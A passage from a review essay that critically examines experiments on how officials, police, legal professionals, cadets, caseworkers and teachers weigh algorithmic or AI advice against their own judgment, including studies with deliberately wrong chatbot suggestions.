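Suppose that each of the three teachers is equally likely to be the weakest. Let "95% accurate" mean that the weakest teacher gets the lowest score 95% of the time, with the errors split evenly between the other two. The odds that the lowest-scoring teacher is the weakest, rather than a given colleague, are then 95 to 2.5, or 38 to 1. Now suppose that the written evaluation points to a different teacher, that it identifies the weakest teacher 80% of the time, and that its errors are independent of the score's. Taken alone, the evaluation gives equivalent odds of 80 to 10, or 8 to 1. Combining the two leaves about an 81% chance that the score is right and a 17% chance that the evaluation is. The evaluation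 would have to be more than 95% accurate before overriding the score was more likely to be correct than following it.

By this standard, most of the citizens and an even larger share of the civil servants chose wrongly. A caseworker can justify ignoring a warning when a false alarm does more harm than a miss, but these participants can't, because one teacher loses a contract whatever they decide. An experiment designed to detect excessive deference may therefore have recorded a great deal of under-reliance. This shouldn't be called algorithm aversion, at least among the citizens, because they rejected the consultant's scores as often as the algorithm's.

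There are good reasons not to accept the 95% figure so readily. The vignette's scores ran from 1 to 10, and it is not obvious what it means for a prediction of 6 to be 95% accurate. A participant might also think that a good teacher does things the score does not measure, so even a perfectly accurate prediction would omit part of what the school cares about. It is also reasonable to want a justification to give the teacher who has to leave, and only the written evaluation provides one.

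Experience with real scores supports some scepticism as well. *D.C. Discloses Mistakes in 'Value Added' Scores* (Ujifusa, 2014) reported that the contractor that calculated Washington's value-added scores made errors for 10% of the 440 teachers it scored in 2012–13. Ratings were too low for 22 teachers and too high for another 22, and the district fired one teacher as a result. Even a correctly calculated score can be wrong about a teacher if the test results behind it were false, as Wysocki suspected.

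Doubt of this kind quickly changes the right decision. If a participant thinks the score is only 70% accurate but accepts that the evaluation is 80% accurate, the chance that the evaluation identifies the right teacher rises from 17% to about 59%, and she should override the score. Overriding would be an error if she believed the score's stated accuracy. To judge a participant's decision, researchers therefore need to know how accurate she thought the score was, as well as which teacher she chose.

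## Experiments in which advice contradicts an official's own judgment

In the school-board vignette, researchers printed the contradicting evidence next to the score. Experienced officials often have a warning signal that is not on the page, which is that the advice conflicts with the view they already hold of the case. Experiments with police officers, legal professionals and military cadets suggest that people in this position mostly stay close to their own view. When they do move, they usually move at least as far toward an algorithm's advice as toward a human expert's. Keeping their own view is a mistake only if the advice was better, however, and several of these experiments had no right answer that could settle which was better.

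### Where would the robbers go?

In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen surveyed 124 Dutch police officers online in the spring of 2021, asking where they would go to intercept fleeing offenders. The vignettes described a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. Each had a map with two possible locations, one of which was recommended by a mock AI system modelled on one that the Dutch police were developing. In the robbery, the offenders had left in a fast car. Officers interviewed beforehand said that such robbers almost always take the highway, so the researchers classed advice to wait near the highway entrance as congruent with officers' judgment and advice to wait at the other location as incongruent. Some participants also saw a one-sentence reason for the recommendation.

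The officers completed 294 vignettes with advice and rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7.

| Average trust in the advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Congruent advice | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Incongruent advice | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted advice significantly more when it matched their own judgment (p = .003), while explanations had no significant effect (p = .328). Even advice that contradicted their judgment scored above the trust scale's midpoint of 4, so Selten and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that officers trust only the recommendations that confirm what they already thought.

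The conflict was also milder than the labels suggest. The researchers used their interviews to decide which advice was congruent and did not ask each participant for a first choice. Afterwards, they asked participants how well the advice matched their professional judgment. By a rough calculation from the reported averages, congruent advice scored about 5.2 out of 7 and incongruent advice about 4.2, so the typical officer did not think that the "incongruent" advice contradicted her. *Can explainable AI mitigate decision-making errors induced by algorithms* (Selten, 2021), a thesis on the same experiment, reports that officers saw no significant difference between the two kinds of advice in the burglary vignette.

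Chance may also have widened the trust gap. Among officers who saw no explanation, those given congruent advice trusted technology in general more than those given incongruent advice (5.60 versus 5.03), a difference about as large as the gap in their trust in the advice. Selten and colleagues point out that the advice itself might have changed officers' trust in technology. Among officers who saw explanations, general trust hardly differed between the two advice groups, and trust in the advice differed by only about 0.27 points.

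The article does not report how often officers followed each kind of advice, which would be the best evidence of what they did. Its statistical results imply that officers chose the recommended location in about 58% of vignettes. Officers who ignored the tool and usually chose the location their training favored would have matched its advice slightly less than half the time, because the advice was incongruent in 162 vignettes and congruent in 132. The tool therefore probably changed some choices, but the total does not show whether it drew officers away from their usual choice or only reinforced it.

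Selten and colleagues found that officers who rated their trust in a recommendation one point higher had about 1.3 times the odds of following it. This is a correlation, because the researchers randomised the advice but not the officers' trust in it. An officer who already favoured the highway would trust advice to go there and would have gone there anyway. The link is also weak, since the overall trust gap between congruent and incongruent advice, about 0.4 points, corresponds to a difference of only about 2 percentage points in how often officers followed it.

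Trusting congruent advice more is not necessarily a bias, either. Suppose an officer is 80% sure that the robbers took the highway, and that a tool with independent information picks the right one of two locations 70% of the time. If the tool also recommends the highway, its advice has about a 90% chance of being right. If it recommends the other location, the chance is about 37%. An officer who reasoned perfectly would therefore trust the congruent advice far more, and would drive to the highway even if the tool recommended the other location. To demonstrate confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, an experiment must show that officers give contrary advice less weight than it deserves. The Dutch experiment could not show this because it had no correct location.

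### Crime reports that mislead

*Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions*, a preliminary draft by González, De Martini and colleagues (2025), describes an experiment that did have correct answers. The participants were 182 captains of the National Police of Colombia, who often decide where patrols go. They saw how many crimes residents had reported in two fictitious neighbourhoods and what share of crimes residents of each place report, and they could earn money by picking the neighbourhood with more actual crime. For example, a neighbourhood with 120 reports and a reporting rate of 75% would have had 160 crimes, while one with 100 reports and a rate of 50% would have had 200, so the neighbourhood with fewer reports would have had more crime.

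The captains chose correctly 77% of the time when the raw reports pointed to the right neighbourhood, but only 41% of the time, worse than guessing, when they had to adjust for reporting rates. For the last six decisions, González and colleagues randomly gave some captains advice from an algorithm that adjusted for reporting rates and others advice from one that used raw reports, and told them which kind they had. In the decisions where adjustment mattered, the adjusting algorithm was right 78% of the time and the raw-reports algorithm 13%.

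The adjusting algorithm did not significantly improve the captains' accuracy in those decisions. Captains who had done badly on earlier decisions of this kind overrode it 68% of the time and the raw-reports algorithm only 20% of the time. Those who had done well showed the opposite pattern. González and colleagues interpret this as selective trust, in which officers accept an algorithm only when it confirms their own rule of thumb.

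Captains who ignored the advice would have produced nearly the same numbers. A captain who always picked the neighbourhood with more reports would have overridden the adjusting algorithm 78% of the time and the raw-reports algorithm 13% of the time, because that is how often each disagreed with that choice. A few lucky guesses would bring these rates close to the observed 68% and 20%. With roughly 30 captains in each of these groups, the data cannot distinguish distrust of contrary advice from disregard of all advice. The difference matters to an agency because better evidence of the tool's accuracy might help with distrust, but not if the officer never considers the advice. In either case, the officers who most needed correcting benefited little from a good algorithm.

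### Forecasting whether someone will reoffend

Unlike Selten and colleagues, Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025) asked participants for their own judgment before showing them advice. *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* reports their survey, in the autumn of 2022, of 1,019 people in the United States with experience in law enforcement or legal work. Participants read short profiles of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, with details such as age, current charge and earlier convictions, and estimated the chance that each defendant would commit another felony within two years. They then saw another forecast and could revise their own.

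Kennedy and colleagues kept the number in this second forecast the same but varied its stated source. They told respondents that it came from a survey of 286 people like them, a judge with more than ten years' experience, or an algorithm based on thousands of past cases. They used a measure called weight of advice to determine how far respondents moved toward the forecast.

Respondents gave the advice less than half weight in 79% of cases. This figure combines all three sources (the survey, the judge and the algorithm), so it does not measure resistance to algorithms in particular. On a 100-point scale, respondents gave the judge about 12 points more weight than the survey, and the algorithm about 6 points more than the judge. Both differences were statistically significant.

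If a respondent first says 40% and the advice is 70%, six points of weight move the final answer by less than 2 percentage points. This helps to explain why final forecasts were only about 1 point closer to the algorithm's advice than to the judge's, a difference that was not significant. The descriptions may also account for some of the preference. Respondents compared one judge with a statistical analysis of thousands of cases, and a reasonable person could favour the larger body of evidence whether or not a machine had produced it. The amount of evidence cannot be the whole explanation, though, since the survey of 286 people had the least influence.

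It is harder to say whether respondents should have moved further toward the advice. Kennedy and colleagues cite earlier research in which lay people with the same details forecast reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used in American courts. If the respondents and the advice were both about that accurate, moving halfway would have been sensible, and most people moved less than that. But the article does not report how accurate either was, so this is a guess.

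The respondents were also less specialised than the title suggests. Only 2.8% of them, about 29 people, had been judges, too few for Kennedy and colleagues to analyse separately. About 42% were lawyers or law students, 31% had been paralegals and 29% had worked in law enforcement, and some belonged to more than one group. Many may never have handled a criminal case. The results therefore apply to legal and police workers broadly, and provide very little evidence about how judges decide on bail.

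### Search warrants and sentences

The same respondents then took part in two experiments that compared sources of advice. Because respondents gave no first answer, these experiments do not measure how much the advice changed anyone's answer. In one, they imagined being a judge whom investigators had asked for a warrant to search a robbery suspect's home. The identification, made with 75% confidence in every case, came from an anonymous informant who saw footage on television, an eyewitness who looked through photographs, or a facial-recognition program.

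Overall, about 48% of respondents were likely to issue the warrant and 42% were unlikely to. On a scale from 0 to 100, support for issuing it was about 5 points higher with facial recognition than with the informant, and almost the same as with the eyewitness. These estimates don't support the statement in Kennedy and colleagues' introduction that respondents relied on the program more than on eyewitnesses. The similar support for facial recognition and eyewitnesses is still not very reassuring, because eyewitnesses are often wrong too and facial recognition has already contributed to wrongful arrests.

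In the sentencing experiment, a first-time offender had pleaded guilty to conspiring to transport cocaine. State guidelines suggested 5 to 15 years in prison, but an adviser called the defendant low-risk and recommended 2 years. Respondents could choose any sentence from 1 to 20 years. Their sentences were closest to the recommendation when it came from a probation officer or a prosecutor, and significantly further from it when it came from a judge or an algorithm. The judge and the algorithm had about the same influence.

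Respondents' preference for an algorithm over a human expert in the reoffending task did not carry over to a sentencing task in the same survey. Kennedy and colleagues suggest one possible reason is that a prosecutor who asks for leniency is more convincing because prosecutors are expected to be harsh. They also note that American courts already use algorithms to forecast risk but do not yet use AI to recommend sentence lengths. Respondents may have distinguished between a prediction, which can prove right or wrong, and a judgment about what someone deserves.

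### Saying one thing and doing another

Kennedy and colleagues also asked respondents to explain their answers, and some explanations did not fit their behaviour well. One person wrote that algorithms "aren't super reliable for human behaviors" but had changed every forecast to match the algorithm's. Another wrote that "Algorithms are good" but had given the algorithm's advice no weight. Kennedy and colleagues do not report how common these mismatches were or how strongly opinion and behaviour were correlated.

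Whether respondents' views as a group contradicted their behaviour depends on what they were asked. In the reoffending experiment, they wrote slightly more favourably about the algorithm's advice than about advice from the judge or the survey, which is consistent with how they acted. When Kennedy and colleagues asked about the growing use of algorithms in bail and sentencing, responses were more negative than positive. A lawyer can consistently find a forecast useful in one case and think that courts should not come to depend on such forecasts. Agencies that survey their staff about AI in general should not assume that those who give sceptical answers will also be sceptical when they use it.

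### Friend or enemy aircraft

Unlike the experiments with forecasts and warrants, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) separated good advice from bad. It also had a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants used features such as the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They practised five times with feedback, then identified aircraft in ten harder images with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds. After most answers, an AI algorithm or a human analyst offered an identification, and participants could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

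Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice was right at random about half the time, so it would also have agreed with a participant's first answer about half the time. Almost nobody has a reason to switch when the advice agrees with them, so participants may have switched in up to 46% of the rounds where it conflicted with their answer. They had reason to doubt their own judgment, because in practice they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, barely better than guessing.

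Participants switched about 1 percentage point less often after AI advice for each additional practice question they had answered correctly. Harder rounds, in which a feature was completely hidden in the image, raised switching by 3.5 points. Participants switched most often when the adviser was described as a human analyst with "extensive testing and training", but when the adviser was described as still in training, they switched more often for the AI than for a human. This also suggests that people have no fixed preference for machines or humans.

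Horowitz and Kahn's best-known finding is how switching varies with people's background in AI, a combination of knowledge, familiarity and experience. They estimate that after AI advice, people with no background switched 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with some background and fell to 16% among those with the most. They liken this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

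The rise from 20% to 25% is better supported than the fall to 16%. Based on the published coefficients, 16% appears to be the estimate for someone with the maximum possible score of 1. Nobody in the study scored above about 0.9, where the same curve gives 19%, and few came close to that score. Only 25 of about 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. More switching also does not necessarily mean more bias, because this measure combines good and bad advice.

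### West Point cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?*, the source of the West Point figures in the previous section, repeated this task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy. It compares the cadets with 702 members of the earlier public sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. It measures the effects of right and wrong AI advice using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

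| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of rounds in which the AI was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

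The headline figures of 3.9% and 9.0% understate how often people accepted wrong advice when they got it. Their denominator of 516 rounds seems to include rounds in which the AI was right or agreed with the participant, although the text describes the figures as covering only rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there would be about 524 rounds with AI advice in total, very close to 516. Using only rounds with wrong advice roughly doubles both rates.

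Even the doubled rates include participants whom wrong advice could not mislead because their first answer was already wrong. If first answers in these rounds were as accurate as in practice, about 11% of cadets who were right at first and then received wrong advice abandoned their correct answer, compared with about 35% of the public. The real figures probably differ somewhat because the test rounds were harder than practice, but wrong advice misled cadets less often than the public whichever of these denominators is used.

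The rates of rejecting correct advice are more misleading, because they probably include everyone who did not switch, even cadets who had the right answer from the start and kept it when the AI agreed. If the AI was right in about half of the 516 rounds, cadets received correct advice about 258 times, and the study counts 229 of those as rejections. It is less likely that cadets actually refused nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The near-identical rates of 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public are therefore poor evidence that cadets were as reluctant as the public to accept good advice, or that either group rejected good advice more than it accepted bad advice. Cadets probably began with fewer wrong answers, so they may even have accepted a larger share of the corrections they needed, but the published counts are not detailed enough to show whether they did.

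The authors suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' resistance to wrong advice, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Skill at the task is an obvious alternative explanation. The difference persisted when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The groups also differed in nationality, and the researchers surveyed them three years apart, during which time AI became far more familiar. All the cadets were volunteers who received a small amount of course credit, and none was yet an officer making decisions in combat.

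Cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in training. Whether it was described as a human or an AI made hardly any difference. The comparison group responded little to either description. In this experiment, the adviser described as well tested was wrong as often as the one described as still in training, so responding to the description was reasonable but could not make the cadets more accurate.

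### How people can prefer both themselves and the machine

A person can be loyal to her own judgment and still prefer algorithms to human advisers. She may move only slightly from her first view whoever advises her, but move further when the advice comes from an algorithm.

Suppose a probation officer thinks a defendant has a 30% chance of reoffending. If a judge says 70%, the officer gives that advice a weight of 0.30 and settles on 42%. If an algorithm says 70%, she gives the advice a weight of 0.36 and settles on about 44%. She relies more on the algorithm than on the judge, but in both cases her final estimate stays much closer to her first one than to the advice.

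Officials can also trust either adviser more when the advice confirms their own judgment. If either had said 35%, the official might have thought the advice more trustworthy because it fitted what she already believed. Selten and colleagues tested only an AI system, without a human adviser making the same recommendation, so their results are compatible with officers treating a colleague's unwelcome advice in the same way. These studies largely agree once it is clear what each one compared, but it remains uncertain how often officials in real work would prefer the algorithm.

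### What expertise protects against

Expertise should help most when an official can check the answer independently of the tool. A skilled caseworker can understand an employer's letter, but she loses much of this advantage if the file leaves out the relevant fact or she has no time to look for it. The aircraft experiments offer only weak support for this idea. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with better practice scores switched slightly less, and that people switched more when the image hid a feature, but neither result distinguishes switching toward good advice from switching toward bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* analyzed wrong advice separately and found no significant link between practice scores and following it.

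In the reoffending experiment, Kennedy and colleagues found no significant differences between lawyers, paralegals and law-enforcement workers in how the source of the advice affected them. Among these professionals, 79% gave the advice less than half weight, compared with 72% of people in an earlier experiment with a national sample. Both samples gave the algorithm about 6 points more weight than the judge. The professionals relied slightly more on their own forecasts, but these results do not show that doing so was justified.

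Experience can also accustom officials to the same mistake. The Colombian captains had at least 12 years in policing and routinely worked with crime reports, yet 37% chose not to look at the reporting rates when they could do so for free. Captains who believed that the crime reports in their own work gave a distorted picture of crime corrected for the problem better, but years of using such reports had not taught every captain that the data could mislead.

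Officials are least protected from an algorithm's error when they make the same error themselves. Captains who neglected reporting rates overrode the raw-reports algorithm in only 20% of the decisions where adjustment mattered, although it was wrong in 87% of them. Because the advice matched their own reasoning, they had no warning that it was wrong. Selten and colleagues raise the same concern about police officers, who are unlikely to correct a biased recommendation that agrees with their own prejudice. An agency that studies only its overrides would miss these errors, because it would have recorded them as cases in which an experienced official reviewed the advice and agreed.

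## Experiments in which the advice is deliberately wrong

Researchers can measure the harm from following bad advice by planting errors. They choose questions with known answers, give right advice on some and wrong advice on others, and count how many more mistakes people make than people without advice. Most of the experiments with police officers and legal professionals could not measure this harm because they lacked either a right answer or a group that worked without advice. A tool's average effect in an experiment with planted errors depends partly on how often the researchers make the advice wrong, so the separate effects of right and wrong advice are a better guide to real tools.

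### Caseworkers and a simulated chatbot

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers recruited through nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. These caseworkers help people apply for the federal food assistance programme formerly called food stamps. Its rules are complicated. For example, only clients who are older or legally disabled can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment.

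Between May and July 2025, each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions with four or five options. Gosciak and colleagues built the questions around errors that auditors often find in real cases, and at least two auditing experts confirmed each answer. They randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work without advice and 94 to see a simulated chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers had collected answers from language models beforehand and picked the most helpful right answer and the most plausible wrong one. They controlled which of the two each caseworker saw, so the chatbot was right 53% of the time for some caseworkers and always right for others.

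| Accuracy of the chatbot | Caseworkers | Average accuracy of the caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Even the worst chatbots raised caseworkers' accuracy by 8 percentage points, and the best raised it by 27. The questions were hard, and random guessing would have scored 20% to 25%, so the caseworkers had plenty of room to improve. Gosciak and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results and estimated that a chatbot neither helps nor hurts when its accuracy is about 48%, almost exactly the caseworkers' accuracy without help.

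These averages combine large gains from right suggestions with large losses from wrong ones. To separate them, Gosciak and colleagues looked at the 35 questions on which at least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion.

| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4 questions) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium (11 questions) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
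| Hard (20 questions) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, where caseworkers should have known enough to spot the error. Accuracy on these questions fell from 75% to about 30%, a relative drop of 60%. Among caseworkers who passed an attention check, it fell by 70%, and Gosciak and colleagues describe the reduction as about two-thirds. So roughly six in ten of the caseworkers who would have answered correctly on their own answered wrongly. That is close to the result in Skitka's flight simulator, where students followed 65% of false instructions, although the tasks had little else in common.

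The result for easy questions needs some caution, partly because there were only four of them. Gosciak and colleagues also classified questions as easy or hard after the experiment, using the scores of the same unaided caseworkers who served as the comparison. A question on which those 31 people happened to do well was more likely to count as easy, which exaggerates the loss from wrong advice on easy questions and the gain from right advice on hard ones. This problem does not affect the overall figures or the results for three questions that every caseworker answered in identical form. On those three, accuracy averaged 58% without a suggestion, 82% with a right one and 25% with a wrong one.

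The figures also allow a rough estimate of how accurate a chatbot must be to help. On easy questions, a right suggestion added about 10 points and a wrong one removed about 45, so the chatbot must be right about 81% of the time (45 ÷ (45 + 10)) for the gains to offset the losses. The same calculation gives 56% for medium questions and 17% for hard ones. A real chatbot that the company Nava built for caseworkers correctly answered 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions and 76% of a set of open-ended questions. Language models may make fewer mistakes on easy questions than these averages suggest, but an agency cannot tell from a single overall accuracy figure whether a tool helps with the questions its staff already handle well.

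### Why the caseworkers did not notice

Caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy (correlation 0.04). They did not follow the worst chatbots significantly less often than the best. The best predictor of whether a caseworker would accept the next suggestion was how often they had accepted earlier ones. Years of experience made little difference to accuracy.

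Rushing does not seem to explain this, since the typical time per question was 37 seconds with suggestions and 38 without. But reading a suggestion takes time, so caseworkers who saw one probably spent less time working out the answer themselves. The aircraft-identification experiments asked for a first answer before showing a suggestion, but Gosciak and colleagues did not, so caseworkers might never have formed a view of their own that the suggestion could contradict.

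Following the chatbot was also more reasonable than the results suggest. On average, caseworkers thought that about 76% of its suggestions were correct. Suppose that a caseworker would answer 75% of easy four-option questions correctly on her own, and that her errors are independent of the chatbot's. When the two disagree, the chatbot is right about 46% of the time and she is right about 44%, so she has almost no reason to prefer either answer. Knowing which rules she remembers well should protect her, because she is much more reliable than 75% on those. The experiment suggests that caseworkers often abandoned this kind of confidence when the chatbot showed them a plausible paragraph.

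The caseworkers were not government employees and did not decide who received benefits. They cover a dozen or more programmes, whereas the officials who rule on applications have more training in this one. Those officials might know the rules better and resist wrong suggestions more often, but they might also trust a tool more if their own agency supplied it. The researchers also asked participants not to look anything up, whereas a caseworker with doubts could normally check, and 63% of participants said they use Google at least once a day.

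About 37% of participants failed the attention check, which came halfway through and told them to select a particular wrong option. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main analysis, reasoning that caseworkers are often distracted at work too. Excluding them changes the results little. Among those who passed, wrong suggestions cut accuracy from 39% to 21% across the 35 questions.

### Good advice that went unused

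Caseworkers also ignored a lot of correct advice. Those whose chatbot was always right answered 65% of hard questions correctly, compared with 22% for unaided caseworkers, but they could have scored 100% by accepting every suggestion. On questions where they would have done no better than guessing on their own, they ignored the chatbot's correct answer about a third of the time.

Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau", because caseworkers' gains seemed to flatten once chatbots passed about 80% accuracy. Average chatbot accuracy rose from roughly 87% in the middle group to 98% in the top group, calculated from the group sizes, while caseworkers' accuracy rose only from 73% to 76%. The flattening is uncertain because the middle group had just 17 people, and the true difference in caseworkers' accuracy between the two groups could plausibly be anything from a loss of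 4 points to a gain of 10. A steady gain of a little over half a point for every extra point of chatbot accuracy fits the results about as well. Either way, caseworkers with better chatbots fell further short of what they would have scored by accepting all the advice, from about 6 points below with the worst chatbots to about 22 points below with the best.

Gosciak and colleagues attribute this gap to a lack of trust. But three-quarters of the caseworkers with a chatbot called it very or extremely helpful, so outright distrust cannot fully explain the gap. They reported using about 70% of its suggestions, close to the share they believed to be correct. Perhaps many of them assumed that about a quarter of the suggestions were wrong and tried to identify them. Someone who cannot tell which suggestions are wrong does better by accepting every suggestion, unless she has a better source.

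The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study also underused accurate predictions, but they performed better when the researchers gave them more information about the patient, so they could use other kinds of help.

With a chatbot as accurate as Nava's, caseworkers would make more mistakes by not using right suggestions than by following wrong ones. If it gave 85 right suggestions and 15 wrong ones on 100 questions like those in the experiment, caseworkers answering at their average rates would get about 18 questions wrong after a right suggestion and about 12 wrong after a wrong one. They would have missed roughly 9 of those 12 without the chatbot, so the bad advice would add about 3 mistakes. In total they would make 30 mistakes, compared with 51 working alone. However, the 3 added mistakes would affect clients whom an unaided caseworker would have advised correctly.

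### Greek teachers and a wrong grade

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment, meaning one whose plan the researchers filed in advance. In it, 1,339 teachers in Greece each reviewed one student exercise in their own subject. The exercise had five parts, and a list told the teacher whether each part was correct. It came with a grade of 5 out of 10, which was always deliberately wrong. For some teachers, the student had four parts right and deserved an 8, while for others the student had one part right and deserved a 2. The researchers also randomly attributed the grade to either a human colleague or an AI system. Each teacher then gave a grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the correct one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off.

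| Grade supplied | Average remaining error, attributed to a colleague | Average remaining error, attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too low (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too high (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers corrected an unfairly low grade less fully when they thought it came from AI than when they thought it came from a human. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label left 0.30 points more error than the human label, an increase of 22%. The unadjusted difference is 0.20 points, or about 14%. When the grade was too high, they found no significant difference between the labels, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out the AI label widening the error by 0.4 points or narrowing it by 0.6.

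The wrong grade seems to have influenced teachers more than the label saying who gave it. On average, roughly half of the 3-point error remained when the grade was too low and about 60% when it was too high, regardless of who had supposedly given it. These averages could mean that some teachers kept the 5 while others corrected it completely, or that most chose a grade in between. Goulas and colleagues write in their introduction that teachers fully closed the gap when the AI's grade was too high, but the average remaining error of 1.81 points contradicts this.

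The remaining error also cannot all be attributed to the wrong suggested grade. Some teachers might have given the student a 7 without any suggestion, because they thought the missing part was the most important or because they mark strictly. Every teacher in this source comparison saw a wrong grade, so without an unaided group it is not possible to tell how many would have done so.

Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that she was most surprised by the gap between the teachers' opinions and their conduct. They rated the AI as less competent, fair and accountable than a colleague, yet deferred more to a harsh AI than to a harsh colleague. Goulas and colleagues' explanation for this is shaky. Their statistical analysis attributes most of the effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI as the more competent of the two,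 but elsewhere they report that teachers rated the human grader's ability higher in both situations. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have been justifying their choice. The greater deference to harsh AI grades is better established than the reason for it. If this deference carries over to government, it would matter most for tools that recommend penalties or withdrawing a benefit.

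### Public employees and language models

Recent randomised trials with government staff include a group that works without AI, but the researchers don't deliberately add errors to the tool's output. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) describes one such trial with 143 employees of the Central Bank of Ireland. Some answered questions about an insurer's long financial report, and others analysed a large insurance dataset. In each task, about half the participants were randomly assigned a tool built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that also produced many of the suggestions in the food-assistance experiment.

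Staff did better with the tool on the document task but worse on the data task. Those who used it to read the report scored 2.21 out of 4 on average, compared with 1.89 for those without it, and said they finished in 33 minutes instead of 50. Part of the gain in scores arose because up to a third of the unaided staff answered certain questions with little more than yes or no, which earned few marks, while the tool produced longer answers. In the data task, staff with the tool scored 32.3 out of 40, 12% lower than the 36.5 scored by those without it, and they saved no time.

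The people in the data task were well placed to catch errors, since most had chosen that task themselves, many worked with data, and 49 of 67 had made no mistakes on an earlier unaided test. Their lower scores fit the results for easy food-assistance questions, where people who could already do the work gained least from help and were harmed most by its mistakes. But the unaided group had a spreadsheet with ready-made summary tables, while the other group had the AI application, so the trial partly compared two ways of analysing data. Fitzpatrick and colleagues could not tell how many of the lost points came from staff accepting a wrong answer. In a follow-up survey with 51 responses, a third of the respondents who had used the tool said they took its answers directly, and half said they combined them with their own knowledge.

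Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested a language model with Colorado state employees who rule on claims for unemployment benefit. The model drafted questions for the claimant or the former employer, which the official could edit or delete. Officials who used the model rated it highly, and their questions were much better than those in past cases, but officials who worked on the same cases without AI did just as well and just as quickly. The improvement over past cases therefore probably came from the conditions of the trial, and without the second group the agency could easily have credited it to the software. The model did not recommend how to decide a claim, so the trial provides little evidence about how officials respond to a wrong recommendation.

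### Evidence on the screen and evidence from memory

Wrong suggestions misled the California caseworkers far more often than scores contradicted by a warning seemed to mislead participants in the Dutch school-board experiments, where about nine in ten decided against the score. This is most likely because the Dutch participants could read the warning next to the score, whereas the caseworkers had to remember the rule, notice that the suggestion broke it, and trust their memory enough to choose a different answer. A caseworker who failed at any of these steps had no evidence except the suggestion.

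Some of the food-assistance questions fell between these two situations. Each caseworker answered four that depended on client details shown on the screen, as with the travel costs. A caseworker could see the client's age, but had to remember why it mattered. Unaided caseworkers got 33% of these questions right, and caseworkers with a wrong suggestion got 7%. With so few questions the figures are rough, but they suggest that displaying a fact does little to warn someone who does not recall the rule that makes it relevant.

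The Greek results are harder to explain this way, because the teachers had a list of right and wrong answers beside the grade and still left much of the error uncorrected. One difference is that Dutch participants had to choose one teacher, whereas a Greek teacher who doubted a 5 could compromise by giving a 6 or a 7 and feel that she had corrected it. Seeing the evidence may make people doubt advice without making them abandon it.

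Trying harder seems to recover only part of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately chose a model that was usually wrong. The participants were not officials. Access to the model's answers cut their accuracy from 27% to 9%. Paying people for correct answers raised it only to 16%, perhaps because thinking longer about a question doesn't help someone who never knew the relevant rule.

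The contrast between displayed and remembered warnings is an inference, because the experiments also differed in other ways. The Dutch participants made one decision and saw a score that was only a number, while the caseworkers made 45 decisions with a chatbot that gave reasons. A direct test would show two groups of caseworkers the same wrong suggestion and give only one group the policy passage that contradicts it. Gosciak and colleagues left such passages out of their simulated chatbot, although Nava's real chatbot includes them. The researchers are now studying whether citations make caseworkers more accurate.

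## Field experiments with working officials

In a field experiment, officials decide real cases and see the algorithm's advice in only some of them, chosen at random. Researchers can then compare decisions made with and without the advice under working conditions, where officials have full files, colleagues, deadlines and supervisors. Such trials have been run in Swiss employment offices, a Wisconsin court and a Colorado child-protection agency. In all three, officials who saw the advice mostly kept to their own judgment when the advice conflicted with it. In Switzerland and Colorado, the advice still seems to have changed what happened to people, in ways that a count of overrides would have missed.

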